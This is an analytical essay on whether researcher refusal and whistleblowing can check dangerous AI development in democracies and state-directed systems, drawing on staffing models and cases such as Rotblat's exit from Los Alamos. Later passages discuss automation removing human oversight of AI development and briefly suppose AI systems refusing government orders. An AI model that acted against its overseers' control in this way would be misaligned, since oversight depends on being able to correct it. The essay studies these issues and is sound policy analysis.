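# Researcher refusal as a safety check in democracies and state-directed systems

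## What researcher refusal is and why safety plans rely on it

Researcher refusal means declining to do scientific or technical work because it seems dangerous or wrong. It is closely related to whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing or danger at one's workplace to someone who may be able to act on it. Both depend on insiders, who know things about a project that outsiders don't. Several plans for making artificial intelligence (AI) safe depend on insiders to refuse or report when a project turns dangerous. The companies and researchers behind these plans mostly work in countries where an engineer who refuses risks losing a job and some money, and perhaps being sued. But China also builds advanced AI, and a state can punish people who object far more severely. Does a check that depends on insiders refusing still work under that threat?

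In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the frontier developers (the companies and institutes that build the most capable AI models). He had spent three years researching how to train such models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he accused both companies, saying "neither company is acting responsibly". Two team leaders still working at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, then publicly backed parts of what he had written. Quitting and speaking up from inside put different kinds of pressure on a company and carry different risks.

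### Kinds of refusal and reporting

The mildest form of refusal is declining a task. The researcher keeps the job but will not run the experiment or write the code, and a manager may hand the work to someone else.

Withholding a signature matters more when the rules forbid work from continuing without it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rulebook for catastrophic risks, requires approval at several points. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, approves relevant decisions to develop or release models and shares the final say on each report about the models' risks with the chief executive. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the board's members, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger already posed by other companies'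 models.

Resigning takes the researcher out of the project altogether.

An insider can also report the danger, either within the organisation or outside it. Anthropic's staff, for example, can report suspected breaches of the policy, by name or anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not answer to that officer. Outside the organisation, an insider can tell an authority such as a regulator or a legislature, or go public through the press, an open letter or a post like Coxon's.

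Real cases mix these acts. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a promise never to disparage the company, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). He therefore resigned, withheld a signature (from a contract rather than a project) and kept his freedom to speak. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public.

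### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert O. Hirschman offered a simple way to sort such acts in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Exit ends a person's own part in what the organisation does. It can also improve the organisation by signalling discontent, as Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* explains, while voice is often more difficult and stressful.

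| Act | Exit or voice | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|
| Declining a task | Exit from the task only; also voice if the researcher gives a reason | Few others can or will do the task |
| Withholding a required signature | Voice | A rule stops the work until someone signs |
| Resigning | Exit; also voice if the leaver explains why | The leaver is hard to replace |
| Reporting internally | Voice | Someone senior has the power and the wish to act |
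| Reporting to an authority | Voice | The authority can investigate and impose penalties |
| Going public | Voice | Customers, voters or legislators put on pressure |

Loyalty makes members slow to leave an organisation, but Hirschman did not equate it with obedience. Unless their loyalty is blind, members who see their organisation declining have a strong motive to speak up and try to save it. Coxon's description of Anthropic fits this fairly well. He wrote that the staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would act as responsibly. That belief can keep worried people from leaving for years. It can also lead them to speak up. Hubinger, for example, wrote as a current employee that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent.

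Exit and voice can also undermine each other. Hirschman observed that the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its sharpest critics. If a laboratory's most worried researchers all resign, there may be nobody left inside who would report the next problem.

This assumes that people can both leave and speak up. Hirschman remarked that finding the best mix of exit and voice is a problem of the rich, and that through most of history people have had little of either. Tufts University's summary describes being unable to leave or speak as a sign of oppression.

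### Safety plans that count on insiders

Company self-regulation relies on insiders most directly, because a developer that writes its own safety rules is also best placed to hide a breach of them. Anthropic promises to share its full, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Anthropic says these employees can raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. The company also promises to investigate reports of noncompliance, tell the board about them every quarter and protect the people who make them from retaliation. It will not use non-disparagement clauses to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. In February 2026 Anthropic widened its reporting channels and added an informal way to ask whether something might be a violation. It published the new rules that March.

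Microsoft has made similar promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety rules, gave Microsoft 75% for its "speak-up culture", based on a passage saying that employees can report concerns anonymously and are protected from retaliation. The grade measures the written policy and cannot show whether anyone has used the channel or what happened to them afterwards. Companies can also change their promises. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that the largest of them had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

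Whistleblower laws are meant to give insiders legal protection. California's AI safety law includes such protections, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies for them (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). Ordinary whistleblower law also falls short for AI because a developer's conduct can be plainly dangerous without breaking any law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a developer that releases a model without following its own safety protocol. An employee who reports this may have no legal violation to point to.

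The most ambitious plans concern treaties. If countries agreed to limit AI development, each would need a way to verify that the others were keeping the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, alongside national intelligence work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds asylum for whistleblowers and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and rates such programmes as highly feasible in under a year. Setting up a channel is probably easier than getting people to use it, because some of them live under governments that would punish them for doing so. The proposal includes asylum for this reason.

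### The four links

For an insider's objection to check a project, four things have to hold. The insider must know of the danger, be willing to act, and be able to bear the cost of acting, and the act must then change what happens. Each link matters only if the ones before it held, so the chance that the whole chain holds is a product:

P(check) = P(knows) × P(willing, given knowledge) × P(can bear the cost, given willingness) × P(changes the outcome, given action)

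The chance that the whole chain holds is the product of the chances at each link, so it falls quickly. If each of four links has an 80% chance of holding, the whole chain holds only about 41% of the time.

A large staff can make up for each person's low chance of acting, but much more easily for reporting than for refusal. Suppose 200 employees read an alarming risk report, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it to someone outside. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. But if all 200 can do the dangerous work and 1% of them decline, the other 198 carry on. One report may be enough to expose a project, while refusal is effective only if many people refuse, or if those who do have a rare skill or must sign off on the work.

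The weak point in that calculation is its assumption that the readers act independently. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research on dishonesty in groups that share a reward, and suggests that a model's release or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. Nolan reported that when Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. That gives employees who hold its stock a shared reason to keep quiet. Employees may also fear that talking to outside reviewers would breach their confidentiality agreements. Fear of a police state would have the same effect, but more strongly, because it would reach all 200 readers at once.

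Some evidence suggests that AI workers are more willing than most to act on such worries. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, cites a survey of British tech workers in which 16% of those working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers as a whole. The survey is old and small, and it provides little evidence about people who would face worse consequences than having to find another job.

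A researcher may be willing to refuse but unable to bear the consequences. Kokotajlo could risk $2 million, but someone with the same convictions, a mortgage and a visa tied to the job might not be able to. Retaliation can also be hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost no one could prove retaliation in such a case, and that coworkers decide for themselves why the person was dismissed.

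The last link is the hardest to measure. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders responded that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days. It adds that AI companies' own chief executives increased that attention by calling for a slowdown, so how much of it Coxon caused is uncertain. Meanwhile, both of his former employers were reportedly working on more powerful models.

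### Conditions by which political systems differ

In the comparison below, a state-directed system is a country where the state can set research aims, control careers and punish dissent without an effective check by courts, press or elections. Like "democracy", the term covers several separate conditions. Four of them matter most for insiders, and they affect different links in the chain.

Independent courts mainly affect what a researcher risks by refusing, because a judge who does not answer to the government can overturn a dismissal or throw out a prosecution. Employers outside the state make it easier to quit. Belfield noted that many tech workers could leave for similarly well-paid jobs elsewhere, but a researcher whose possible employers all take orders from the same ministry does not have that option. A free press gives researchers who speak out an audience, and sometimes protects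 them as well. OpenAI backed down over Kokotajlo's equity under media coverage, when the law offered him little protection. The fourth condition is freedom to leave the country. An exit restriction, a rule that stops a person from leaving or requires official permission, keeps a researcher within reach of the state even after quitting.

Belfield also treats the American dispute over military AI as a contest among "veto players", actors who must all agree before anything can change. He counts employees, management and the government as the three players, and suggests that management and the government seem to have thought they were the only two. Where the state runs the laboratory and controls the researcher's next job, management and government are in effect one player, with powerful means of keeping employees from becoming a second. Employees there may still have some leverage, because rare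 experts are hard to replace in any political system. But bargaining power, in the definition Belfield uses, also depends on being able to avoid or absorb one's own costs, which a state-directed system can make very high.

The conditions can differ between jobs in the same country. An American engineer at a commercial AI company can usually quit, join a competitor and talk to a journalist, within the limits of a confidentiality agreement. An American doing classified work can also quit, but may face prosecution for telling a journalist why, because disclosing that work to people without clearance is a crime. In a state-directed system, a programmer at a private company may have several possible employers, while a weapons physicist may have only one.

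Company practice does not differ simply by country either. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found major gaps in governance, including whistleblowing policies, at both American companies (xAI and Meta) and Chinese ones (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud). But a whistleblowing policy binds only the company that adopts it, so employees at Meta and Alibaba Cloud would still face very different governments even if their companies had identical policies.

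## When a refusal stops or slows a project

Under any government, a researcher's refusal will not hold up a project if someone else does the work. This replacement objection applies when many more people can do the work than the project needs, but not when the project has few people to spare.

### How many people a project can lose

A simple staffing model, which is only an illustration, makes the claim easier to test. Suppose that n people are able to do the work, that the project needs k of them, and that each person refuses independently with probability r. The project can spare n − k people and stalls if more than that refuse. The chance of this is

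P(stall) = Σ C(n, i) × rⁱ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from n − k + 1 to n

where C(n, i) is the number of different groups of i people in a pool of n. The inputs below are hypothetical.

| Situation | Able to do the work (n) | Needed (k) | Chance that each refuses (r) | Chance that the project stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small team | 10 | 8 | 30% | 62% |
| Small team under threat of punishment | 10 | 8 | 5% | 1% |
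| Small project, large pool | 100 | 8 | 30% | Almost 0 |
| Large project, large pool | 100 | 80 | 30% | 98% |
| Large project under threat of punishment | 100 | 80 | 5% | Almost 0 |

Punishment does more damage than it might seem to, because cutting each person's chance of refusing to a sixth cuts the small team's chance of stalling to less than a fiftieth. The replacement objection is strongest in the third row, where a hundred people could do the work of eight. But a large pool protects a project only if most of the pool is spare. When the project needs 80 of the 100, it can lose only 20, but about 30 will drop out if each person has a 30% chance of refusing.

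A state-directed system can lower r by punishing people who refuse, and raise n by moving scientists from other institutes onto the project. A private company in a democracy has to persuade those scientists to join.

The weakest part of the model is the assumption that people refuse independently, because colleagues see the same evidence and talk to each other. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance of a discovery so alarming that everyone refuses, and that otherwise nobody does. Each person's chance of refusing is still 30%, but the project now stalls 30% of the time, whatever its size. That is about half the earlier figure for the small team, but far more than the almost zero chance for the small project with a pool of 100. Shared alarm therefore matters most where independent refusals would almost never stall the project. Pledges and petitions are partly attempts to create that shared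 alarm.

Employers can make refusals less likely to stall a project by choosing whom they hire. If 30 of 100 qualified people would certainly refuse and the other 70 never would, a project that hires ten at random and needs eight willing to work would stall about 63% of the time. If the employer can identify the 30 and avoid hiring them, the project never stalls, and the employer doesn't have to punish anyone. Objectors make this easier when they stay away or resign, since those who remain are on average more willing.

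### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

In January 1944, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the British team at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. He had begun working on a bomb in England in 1939 because he feared that Germany would build one and thought that only a bomb on the other side could deter Hitler from using it.

*Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay Rotblat wrote some forty years later, describes what changed his mind. At a dinner in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies and were dying by the thousands every day on the Eastern Front. The physicist Niels Bohr also talked to Rotblat about the danger of a nuclear arms race after the war. Then in October, James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him of intelligence that Germany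 was not working on a bomb. Rotblat had lost his one reason for being there, and he asked to leave. He gave the October date in 1989, in the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, and stood by it when the interviewer pointed out that direct evidence came only later.

The laboratory's intelligence chief responded by showing Chadwick a thick dossier on Rotblat. Agents had followed him for months. According to the file, he planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland, parachute in and hand over the secrets of the bomb. He had in fact been meeting a young woman in Santa Fe, to help her, he said, with a private problem. Chadwick had given him permission, but the meetings broke a security rule. The agents had given dates and places for conversations, and Rotblat could show that he had been elsewhere.

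The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. His colleagues gave him a party, and he sailed on Christmas Eve. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York, and he never recovered it.

The first atomic test took place less than seven months later. Rotblat had been measuring the gamma rays that accompany nuclear fission, which was useful but was not delaying the bomb. He remembered the main difficulty as shaping explosives to squeeze the bomb's core evenly, which was not his field.

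Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined out of fear of a German bomb, but the news about Germany did not set off many refusals. The Nuclear Museum calls him the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. The order to keep quiet partly explains this, since it stopped him from discussing the question with anyone once he had announced his decision. But in conversations before then and long afterwards, he heard other reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some colleagues believed that it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work at all, so even an open resignation might have persuaded only a few.

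### Lost labour, delay and the signal to others

A refusal always deprives a project of some labour. It causes delay only if the rest of the project depends on the missing work and a replacement takes time to find or train. It may also show colleagues, the public or a government that somebody who knows the project thinks it is wrong or dangerous.

Los Alamos lost one experimental physicist when Rotblat left, and he mentioned no delay as a result. He campaigned against nuclear weapons for the rest of his life and helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists discuss the danger of these weapons. But he avoided talking about his departure for decades, until the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* pressed him to write about it, so any public signal from his refusal came very late.

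Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, by contrast, drew public attention at once. A refusal like his can matter politically without slowing the work, but only if people hear about it. A government that can silence the person who refuses can therefore prevent that political effect, even when it cannot make the person work.

### Skills that take years to replace

The length of any delay depends on how long a replacement takes to learn the job. In a 1995 essay reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down, store and copy. They defined tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in *Learning to build the bomb*, Physics Today). Riding a bicycle is the familiar example, because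 nobody learns it from a manual.

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. One of them estimated that the United States had about fifty good weapons designers in the late 1980s. A newcomer with the right background in physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried to write all this knowledge down in a classified textbook and found he could not. At those rates, if thirty of the fifty had refused together, the laboratories would have needed years to replace them, however much they paid.

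The history of attempts to copy the first bomb supports this. Klaus Fuchs, a spy on the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the bomb. Stalin gave the work enormous priority, but the Soviet team still took four years to build its copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain took five years, although more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, partly because other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff. Nobody there was refusing on moral grounds, but a staff shortage slows a project whatever its cause.

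Iraq later tried to overcome the problem by spending money. *Wasting assets*, a short version of MacKenzie's argument in the London Review of Books, describes a programme with up to seven thousand scientists, twenty thousand workers and plenty of Western equipment. The programme still progressed slowly because its staff could not acquire the skills quickly enough. An Israeli air raid on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 also set it back, so missing skills explain only part of the failure.

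This evidence bears on refusal indirectly, because MacKenzie and Spinardi were asking whether humanity could forget how to make nuclear weapons if it stopped for a couple of generations. They acknowledged that the designers had a motive for stressing their own judgement, since it gave them an argument against a ban on nuclear testing. They also pointed out that most of these programmes had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium, which makes it hard to say how long the design work alone took. And the Soviet Union, France and China all succeeded without extensive personal contact with anyone who had already built a bomb. The scarcity of these skills would therefore probably delay a project by years, but not stop it permanently.

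Individual designers are also less indispensable than their small number suggests, because they review each other's work and so share much of their judgement. Los Alamos was planned for 38 scientists and assistants but grew to a technical staff of about 3,000, so the effect of a departure depended heavily on who left. Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on the motion of fluids, reportedly supplied most of the simple physical insights behind the method of squeezing the core. If he had refused to help, the project might have lost far more time than it did when Rotblat left.

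A refusal can even help a rival. The bombs of 1945 proved that an atomic weapon could be built, and MacKenzie and Spinardi count this among the reasons the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into an all-out programme. A scientist who publicly quits because a weapon is about to work gives other countries similar, though weaker, evidence that it can be built.

### Automation leaves fewer people to refuse

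Automation reduces k, the number of people a project needs. In the earlier example of a small team, ten people each have a 30% chance of refusing. If the project needs five of them instead of eight, its chance of stalling falls from 62% to about 5%. If it needs only two, the chance is about one in 7,000. At that point, whether the country protects or punishes people who refuse makes almost no difference to the project.

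Frontier developers have already automated much of their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that by May 2026 its AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the prospectus for the company's stock market listing, reports that the share was above 90% by September. Each engineer was adding, on average, more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code as of April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn.

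The change goes beyond writing code. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) concludes that these companies are close to handing all execution of AI research to AI. In November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday, so humans contributed about 15% of the total effort.

These figures do not measure k directly. AI does much work that nobody would have paid a person to do, so a company whose AI writes 90% of the code may still need far more than a tenth of its engineers. But engineers who refuse to write code have lost most of their power to delay a project when a colleague can have AI write it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that if AI development needs fewer researchers, fewer people could control it and society could have less oversight of it.

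AI also weakens the protection that scarce skills used to give. A human expert takes years to train and can't be copied. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI systems can be copied for the price of the computing power. Once a system has learned a rare skill, its owner can run as many copies as the hardware allows. The paper also expects human workers and unions to lose leverage, and harmful industries to have little trouble finding competent AI workers.

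They make a similar argument about the state. A government keeps power through its police, intelligence services and army, which all depend on people. It cannot mistreat those people or their communities too badly, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others do. These people can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organisations. AI surveillance and autonomous military units would weaken both of these limits on power.

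Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, so those people's ability to refuse orders is one of the few checks that exist in every political system. A state-directed system would lose more without it, because it has no independent courts or competitive elections. The argument that AI could remove this check is a forecast, since no government has replaced its police or army with machines. It also assumes that AI systems obey the government. They may refuse orders too, but a government that controls their training can try to remove that tendency.

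### The human roles that remain

People still do some of the work of AI development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. That gap may close soon, because the paper tentatively extrapolates that by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take people months.

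Jobs that involve deciding and approving may last longer. Google engineers still have to approve AI-generated code, and Anthropic's most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. According to Europa Press, Anthropic also does not expect to be able to safely let Claude build successive generations of models without meaningful human oversight, and it is considering changes to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to keep humans in charge.

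Nuclear weapons design offers a precedent. During the Second World War, a group of women at Los Alamos, most of them scientists' wives, spent weeks doing the bomb's arithmetic on hand-operated calculators. By the 1980s, computer programs of up to a million lines did such work. The laboratories no longer needed people to do the sums, but they still needed experienced designers to judge when to trust the results.

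If the remaining human work is mostly approval, the most effective way to refuse is to withhold a signature. If two named people must both approve a release and each has an independent 30% chance of refusing, the release stalls 51% of the time, no matter how much of the work AI has done. But this check depends on the approval rule, and a company can rewrite its own rule or appoint somebody more willing. In a state-directed system, the government can do so for it. Choosing two loyal people is also much easier than screening a staff of thousands.

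## The legal right to decline a task

Researchers are more likely to refuse dangerous work if they can keep their jobs afterwards. Employment law can therefore raise the share of staff who refuse (r in the staffing model). It can also keep objectors inside the organisation, where they may notice the next problem.

No court in a democracy will force an ordinary employee to do a task, but employees who refuse one often have no legal protection from dismissal. Some laws protect employees who refuse work that might injure them, others protect those who refuse to take part in kinds of research that many people find immoral, and still others bar dismissals that violate a wider legal principle.

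### Work that endangers the worker

The leading American case on refusing unsafe work, the Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall, Secretary of Labor* (1980), began in an appliance factory in Marion, Ohio. Conveyors carried parts overhead, and a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught whatever fell off. Maintenance workers had to clear the screen and sometimes stepped onto it. Several fell partly through. One fell all the way to the floor and survived, and in June 1974 another fell to his death.

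Two of the maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, complained to the plant's managers. On 9 July they asked the safety director how to contact the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety. He told them, but added that they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing. The next night their foreman ordered them to work on an old section of the screen. They refused, lost six hours' pay and received written reprimands.

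The Secretary of Labor sued Whirlpool over their treatment, relying on a regulation under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The regulation protects an employee who refuses a task in good faith if a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury and there is too little time to remove it through OSHA's normal procedures. Where possible, the employee must also have first asked the employer to correct the danger. Whirlpool objected that Congress had considered and rejected a right to "strike with pay". The court unanimously upheld the regulation, noting that it does not require employers to pay people for work they refuse to do.

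Even for factory workers this right is narrow. In general, the Act does not give American employees a right to walk off the job because conditions seem unsafe. Those who rely on the exception lose its protection if a court later finds that they acted unreasonably or in bad faith. The exception also covers only their own exposure to the danger. Deemer and Cornwell could stay off the screen, but the regulation gave them no power to make Whirlpool repair it or to keep others off it.

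Convention 155 of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, similarly protects workers who leave a situation they reasonably believe presents an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. China has ratified the convention, but the United States has not.

China's Work Safety Law lets workers refuse orders that break safety rules or force them into hazardous operations, and it bars employers from cutting their pay or ending their contract in response. Under the Labour Contract Law, refusing such an order is not a breach of contract. The Work Safety Law also lets workers stop work and leave in an emergency that directly threatens them. As written, these protections are more generous than the American rule, because the order does not have to create an imminent danger of death and the employer may not dock wages. But they depend on courts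 to enforce them, which is probably least likely when the government itself wants the work done.

These rules give little help to someone who fears for the public. An engineer training a dangerous AI model is in no more danger than anyone else. A large enough catastrophe would kill the engineer too, but a risk spread over years is hard to fit into a regulation about workplace hazards that leave no time to call an inspector. The Chinese right to refuse rule-breaking orders is a little wider, since a crane operator could presumably use it to refuse a lift that endangers passers-by. But it applies only when the order breaks a safety rule, and those rules mostly concern industrial accidents.

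### Conscience clauses for research

A conscience clause is a legal provision that lets a person decline specified work on moral grounds, even if the work does not endanger them. Several countries have such clauses for particular kinds of research.

| Law | Who may refuse | What they may refuse | Protection or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church Amendments (United States) | Health care staff at institutions with federal health research money, and individuals asked to work on research that the federal health department funds | Research that conflicts with their religious beliefs or moral convictions | A complaint to the department, which can put the institution's funding at risk; courts have generally not let individuals sue under the amendments |
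| Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, section 38 (United Kingdom) | Anyone with a conscientious objection, which they must prove if the matter reaches court | Any activity that the Act governs, including research on human embryos | No duty to take part; the section has no remedy of its own, so someone who loses their job must use ordinary employment law |
| Public Health Code, clause on embryo research (France) | Researchers, engineers, technicians, research assistants, doctors and medical auxiliaries | Authorised research on human embryos and embryonic stem cells | No duty to take part; the clause has no remedy of its own |
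| Law 413/1993 (Italy) | Doctors, researchers, technicians, nurses and university students who have declared an objection | Taking a direct part in experiments on animals | A ban on unfavourable treatment, and a right to other work at the same grade and pay where the existing posts allow it |

Most of these clauses settle one old controversy each, and none mentions AI. The American clause has the broadest wording. Someone building an AI model with a federal health grant could perhaps rely on it, but it does not cover a frontier developer that trains models with its investors' money.

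The Italian law gives employees the clearest protection because it specifies what the employer must do with an objector. Applicants are also expected to declare their objection when they apply. This is fair to employers, who can plan around it, but it also lets them avoid hiring objectors. The law forbids such discrimination, though a rejected applicant would struggle to prove it.

These clauses protect the objector's integrity. Legislators assumed that the research would continue with other staff, and it usually does. But the clauses can obstruct an activity if enough people use them. In Italy, so many gynaecologists have used a similar right to refuse to perform abortions that some hospitals struggle to provide them. A conscience clause for AI could in principle obstruct a training run in the same way, but a legislature would first have to decide which work the clause covers.

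### Grace Pierce and the saccharin formula

Without a clause of this kind, a researcher has to rely on general employment law. In much of the United States, the default is employment at will, under which either side can end the job at any time and for any reason.

Grace Pierce, a physician, directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical as an at-will employee. In the spring of 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid medicine for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The proposed formula contained saccharin, a sweetener then suspected of causing cancer. At first the whole team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States. A version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. But the company's marketing division apparently wanted to go ahead, and everyone on the team except Pierce decided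 to continue.

Pierce objected in a memorandum and then in person. According to an earlier appeal ruling, also called *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corporation*, she felt she could not in good conscience give the formula to old people and children, and that the Hippocratic oath required her to refuse. Her supervisor took her off the project and asked her to choose another. Her salary would not have fallen, but she concluded that the company was demoting her and resigned in June. She then sued for the loss of her job.

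The trial judge dismissed Pierce's claim, and the first appeal court revived it. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey ended the case without a trial. The judges ruled against her even after assuming, for the sake of argument, that she had lost her job solely because of the dispute over loperamide.

They did, however, create a new right for other employees in New Jersey. Employers could no longer dismiss someone for refusing to do something that would violate "a clear mandate of public policy". Such a mandate could come from legislation, regulations, court decisions or, in some cases, a professional code of ethics, but not from an employee's personal morals alone.

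Pierce could not identify a clear mandate. She had called saccharin controversial rather than harmful, and accepted that her supervisor was entitled to a different opinion. The passage she cited from the Hippocratic oath, about never doing harm, was too general to forbid laboratory work. The judges also relied heavily on the fact that nobody was about to take the drug, since Ortho needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing it on people and had not yet applied.

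The majority feared that "chaos would result" if one doctor's conscience could decide whether a project continued. This exaggerates the stakes. Pierce sought damages, and Ortho had already removed her from the team and continued the project without her. A ruling in her favour would have made it more expensive to push out a researcher who refused, but the company could still have developed the drug.

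One judge, Morris Pashman, dissented. He accepted the new rule but thought that Pierce deserved a trial under it. He listed several codes she could have cited, including the Nuremberg Code and the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, which make a doctor's part in human experiments depend on the doctor's own judgement of the risk. The majority replied that Pierce had not relied on any of them. The case therefore leaves some hope for professionals who can identify a relevant passage in a professional code, but very little for those whose profession has no such code.

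The ruling also offers limited reassurance about AI because its reasoning relied on the FDA's role. The majority remarked that the case would have been very different if the FDA had rejected the drug and Ortho had insisted on human testing anyway. The regulator's decision would then have supported a refusal. A researcher who sees a danger before any regulator does has a much weaker claim, even though an insider's knowledge is most useful then. And if a developer can train a model and start using it without official approval, no later checkpoint makes an early refusal unnecessary.

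### Conscience in German employment law

German courts start from the employee's conscience, which the constitution protects. The leading case reached the Federal Labour Court in 1989. Doctors in a pharmaceutical company's research department had refused to work on a drug to suppress vomiting. The drug had ordinary medical uses, but company documents also mentioned a possible market among soldiers with radiation sickness in a nuclear war. The doctors did not want to help make such a war easier to fight, and the company dismissed them.

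Lower courts sided with the company. The Federal Labour Court set their decision aside and sent the dispute back for a proper weighing of the doctors' interests. It held that an employer may not assign work that puts an employee in an avoidable conflict of conscience. But if the company had no other suitable work for the doctors, dismissing them might still be lawful.

The Munich Labour Court's judgment *Verpflichtung eines Arbeitnehmers zum Fahren einer "Bundeswehrtram"* (ArbG München, 2026) shows how this weighing works. A decision of conscience is any serious moral decision, made in terms of good and evil, that a person feels bound by and could not act against without serious distress. The employee has to explain the conflict and exactly which duties it affects. If the conflict is genuine, the court balances freedom of conscience against the employer's freedom to run a business, without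 judging whether the employee's moral view is correct or important. Following the 1989 ruling, it considers how severe the intrusion is, how likely it is to happen again, and how far the employee accepted limits on their freedom by signing the contract.

The Munich case concerned a tram in army camouflage that carried a recruitment slogan for the German armed forces. One driver, a recognised conscientious objector since 1993, wrote to management with two colleagues to explain that they could not drive it. The company refused to make an exception. When the tram turned up on his shift in May 2025, he radioed the dispatcher and asked for another vehicle. He got one, but later received a written warning.

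The judges believed him and still ruled that he must drive the tram. They thought that carrying an advertisement was peripheral to his pacifism, whose core was refusing to bear arms. He had been assigned the tram once in 21 months, and they said they would have assessed regular assignments differently. The company could easily have planned around one driver, but it would then have had to treat its other employees, about 5,000 people, the same way. His appeal is pending.

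Employees have done better elsewhere. In 2008 a department store told a Muslim shop assistant to work in its drinks section. He refused to help distribute alcohol in any way, and the store dismissed him, as GÖRG's *On the effectiveness of a dismissal based on an employee's refusal* recounts. A regional court upheld the dismissal, but the Federal Labour Court overturned that decision. Its ruling, *Kündigung wegen Glaubenskonflikts* (2011), holds that an employer who insists on such work may be misusing its discretion. As in 1989, the employer might still be able to dismiss someone if it could find no other useful work for them.

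A case closer to AI is that of Major Florian Pfaff, who was helping to develop a program to connect the German forces' computer networks. He stopped when the Iraq war began in 2003, because his superiors could not rule out that American forces in Germany would use it. A military court demoted him to captain, but a higher court restored his rank, according to The Week's *A soldier’s right to disobey*. The judges held that an order could not override freedom of conscience, even for a soldier on active service, as DW's *Court Backs Soldier's Anti-Iraq War Stance* (2005) reported. Pfaff would have contributed to the war only indirectly, if at all, so the ruling was more generous than the one in the tram driver's case.

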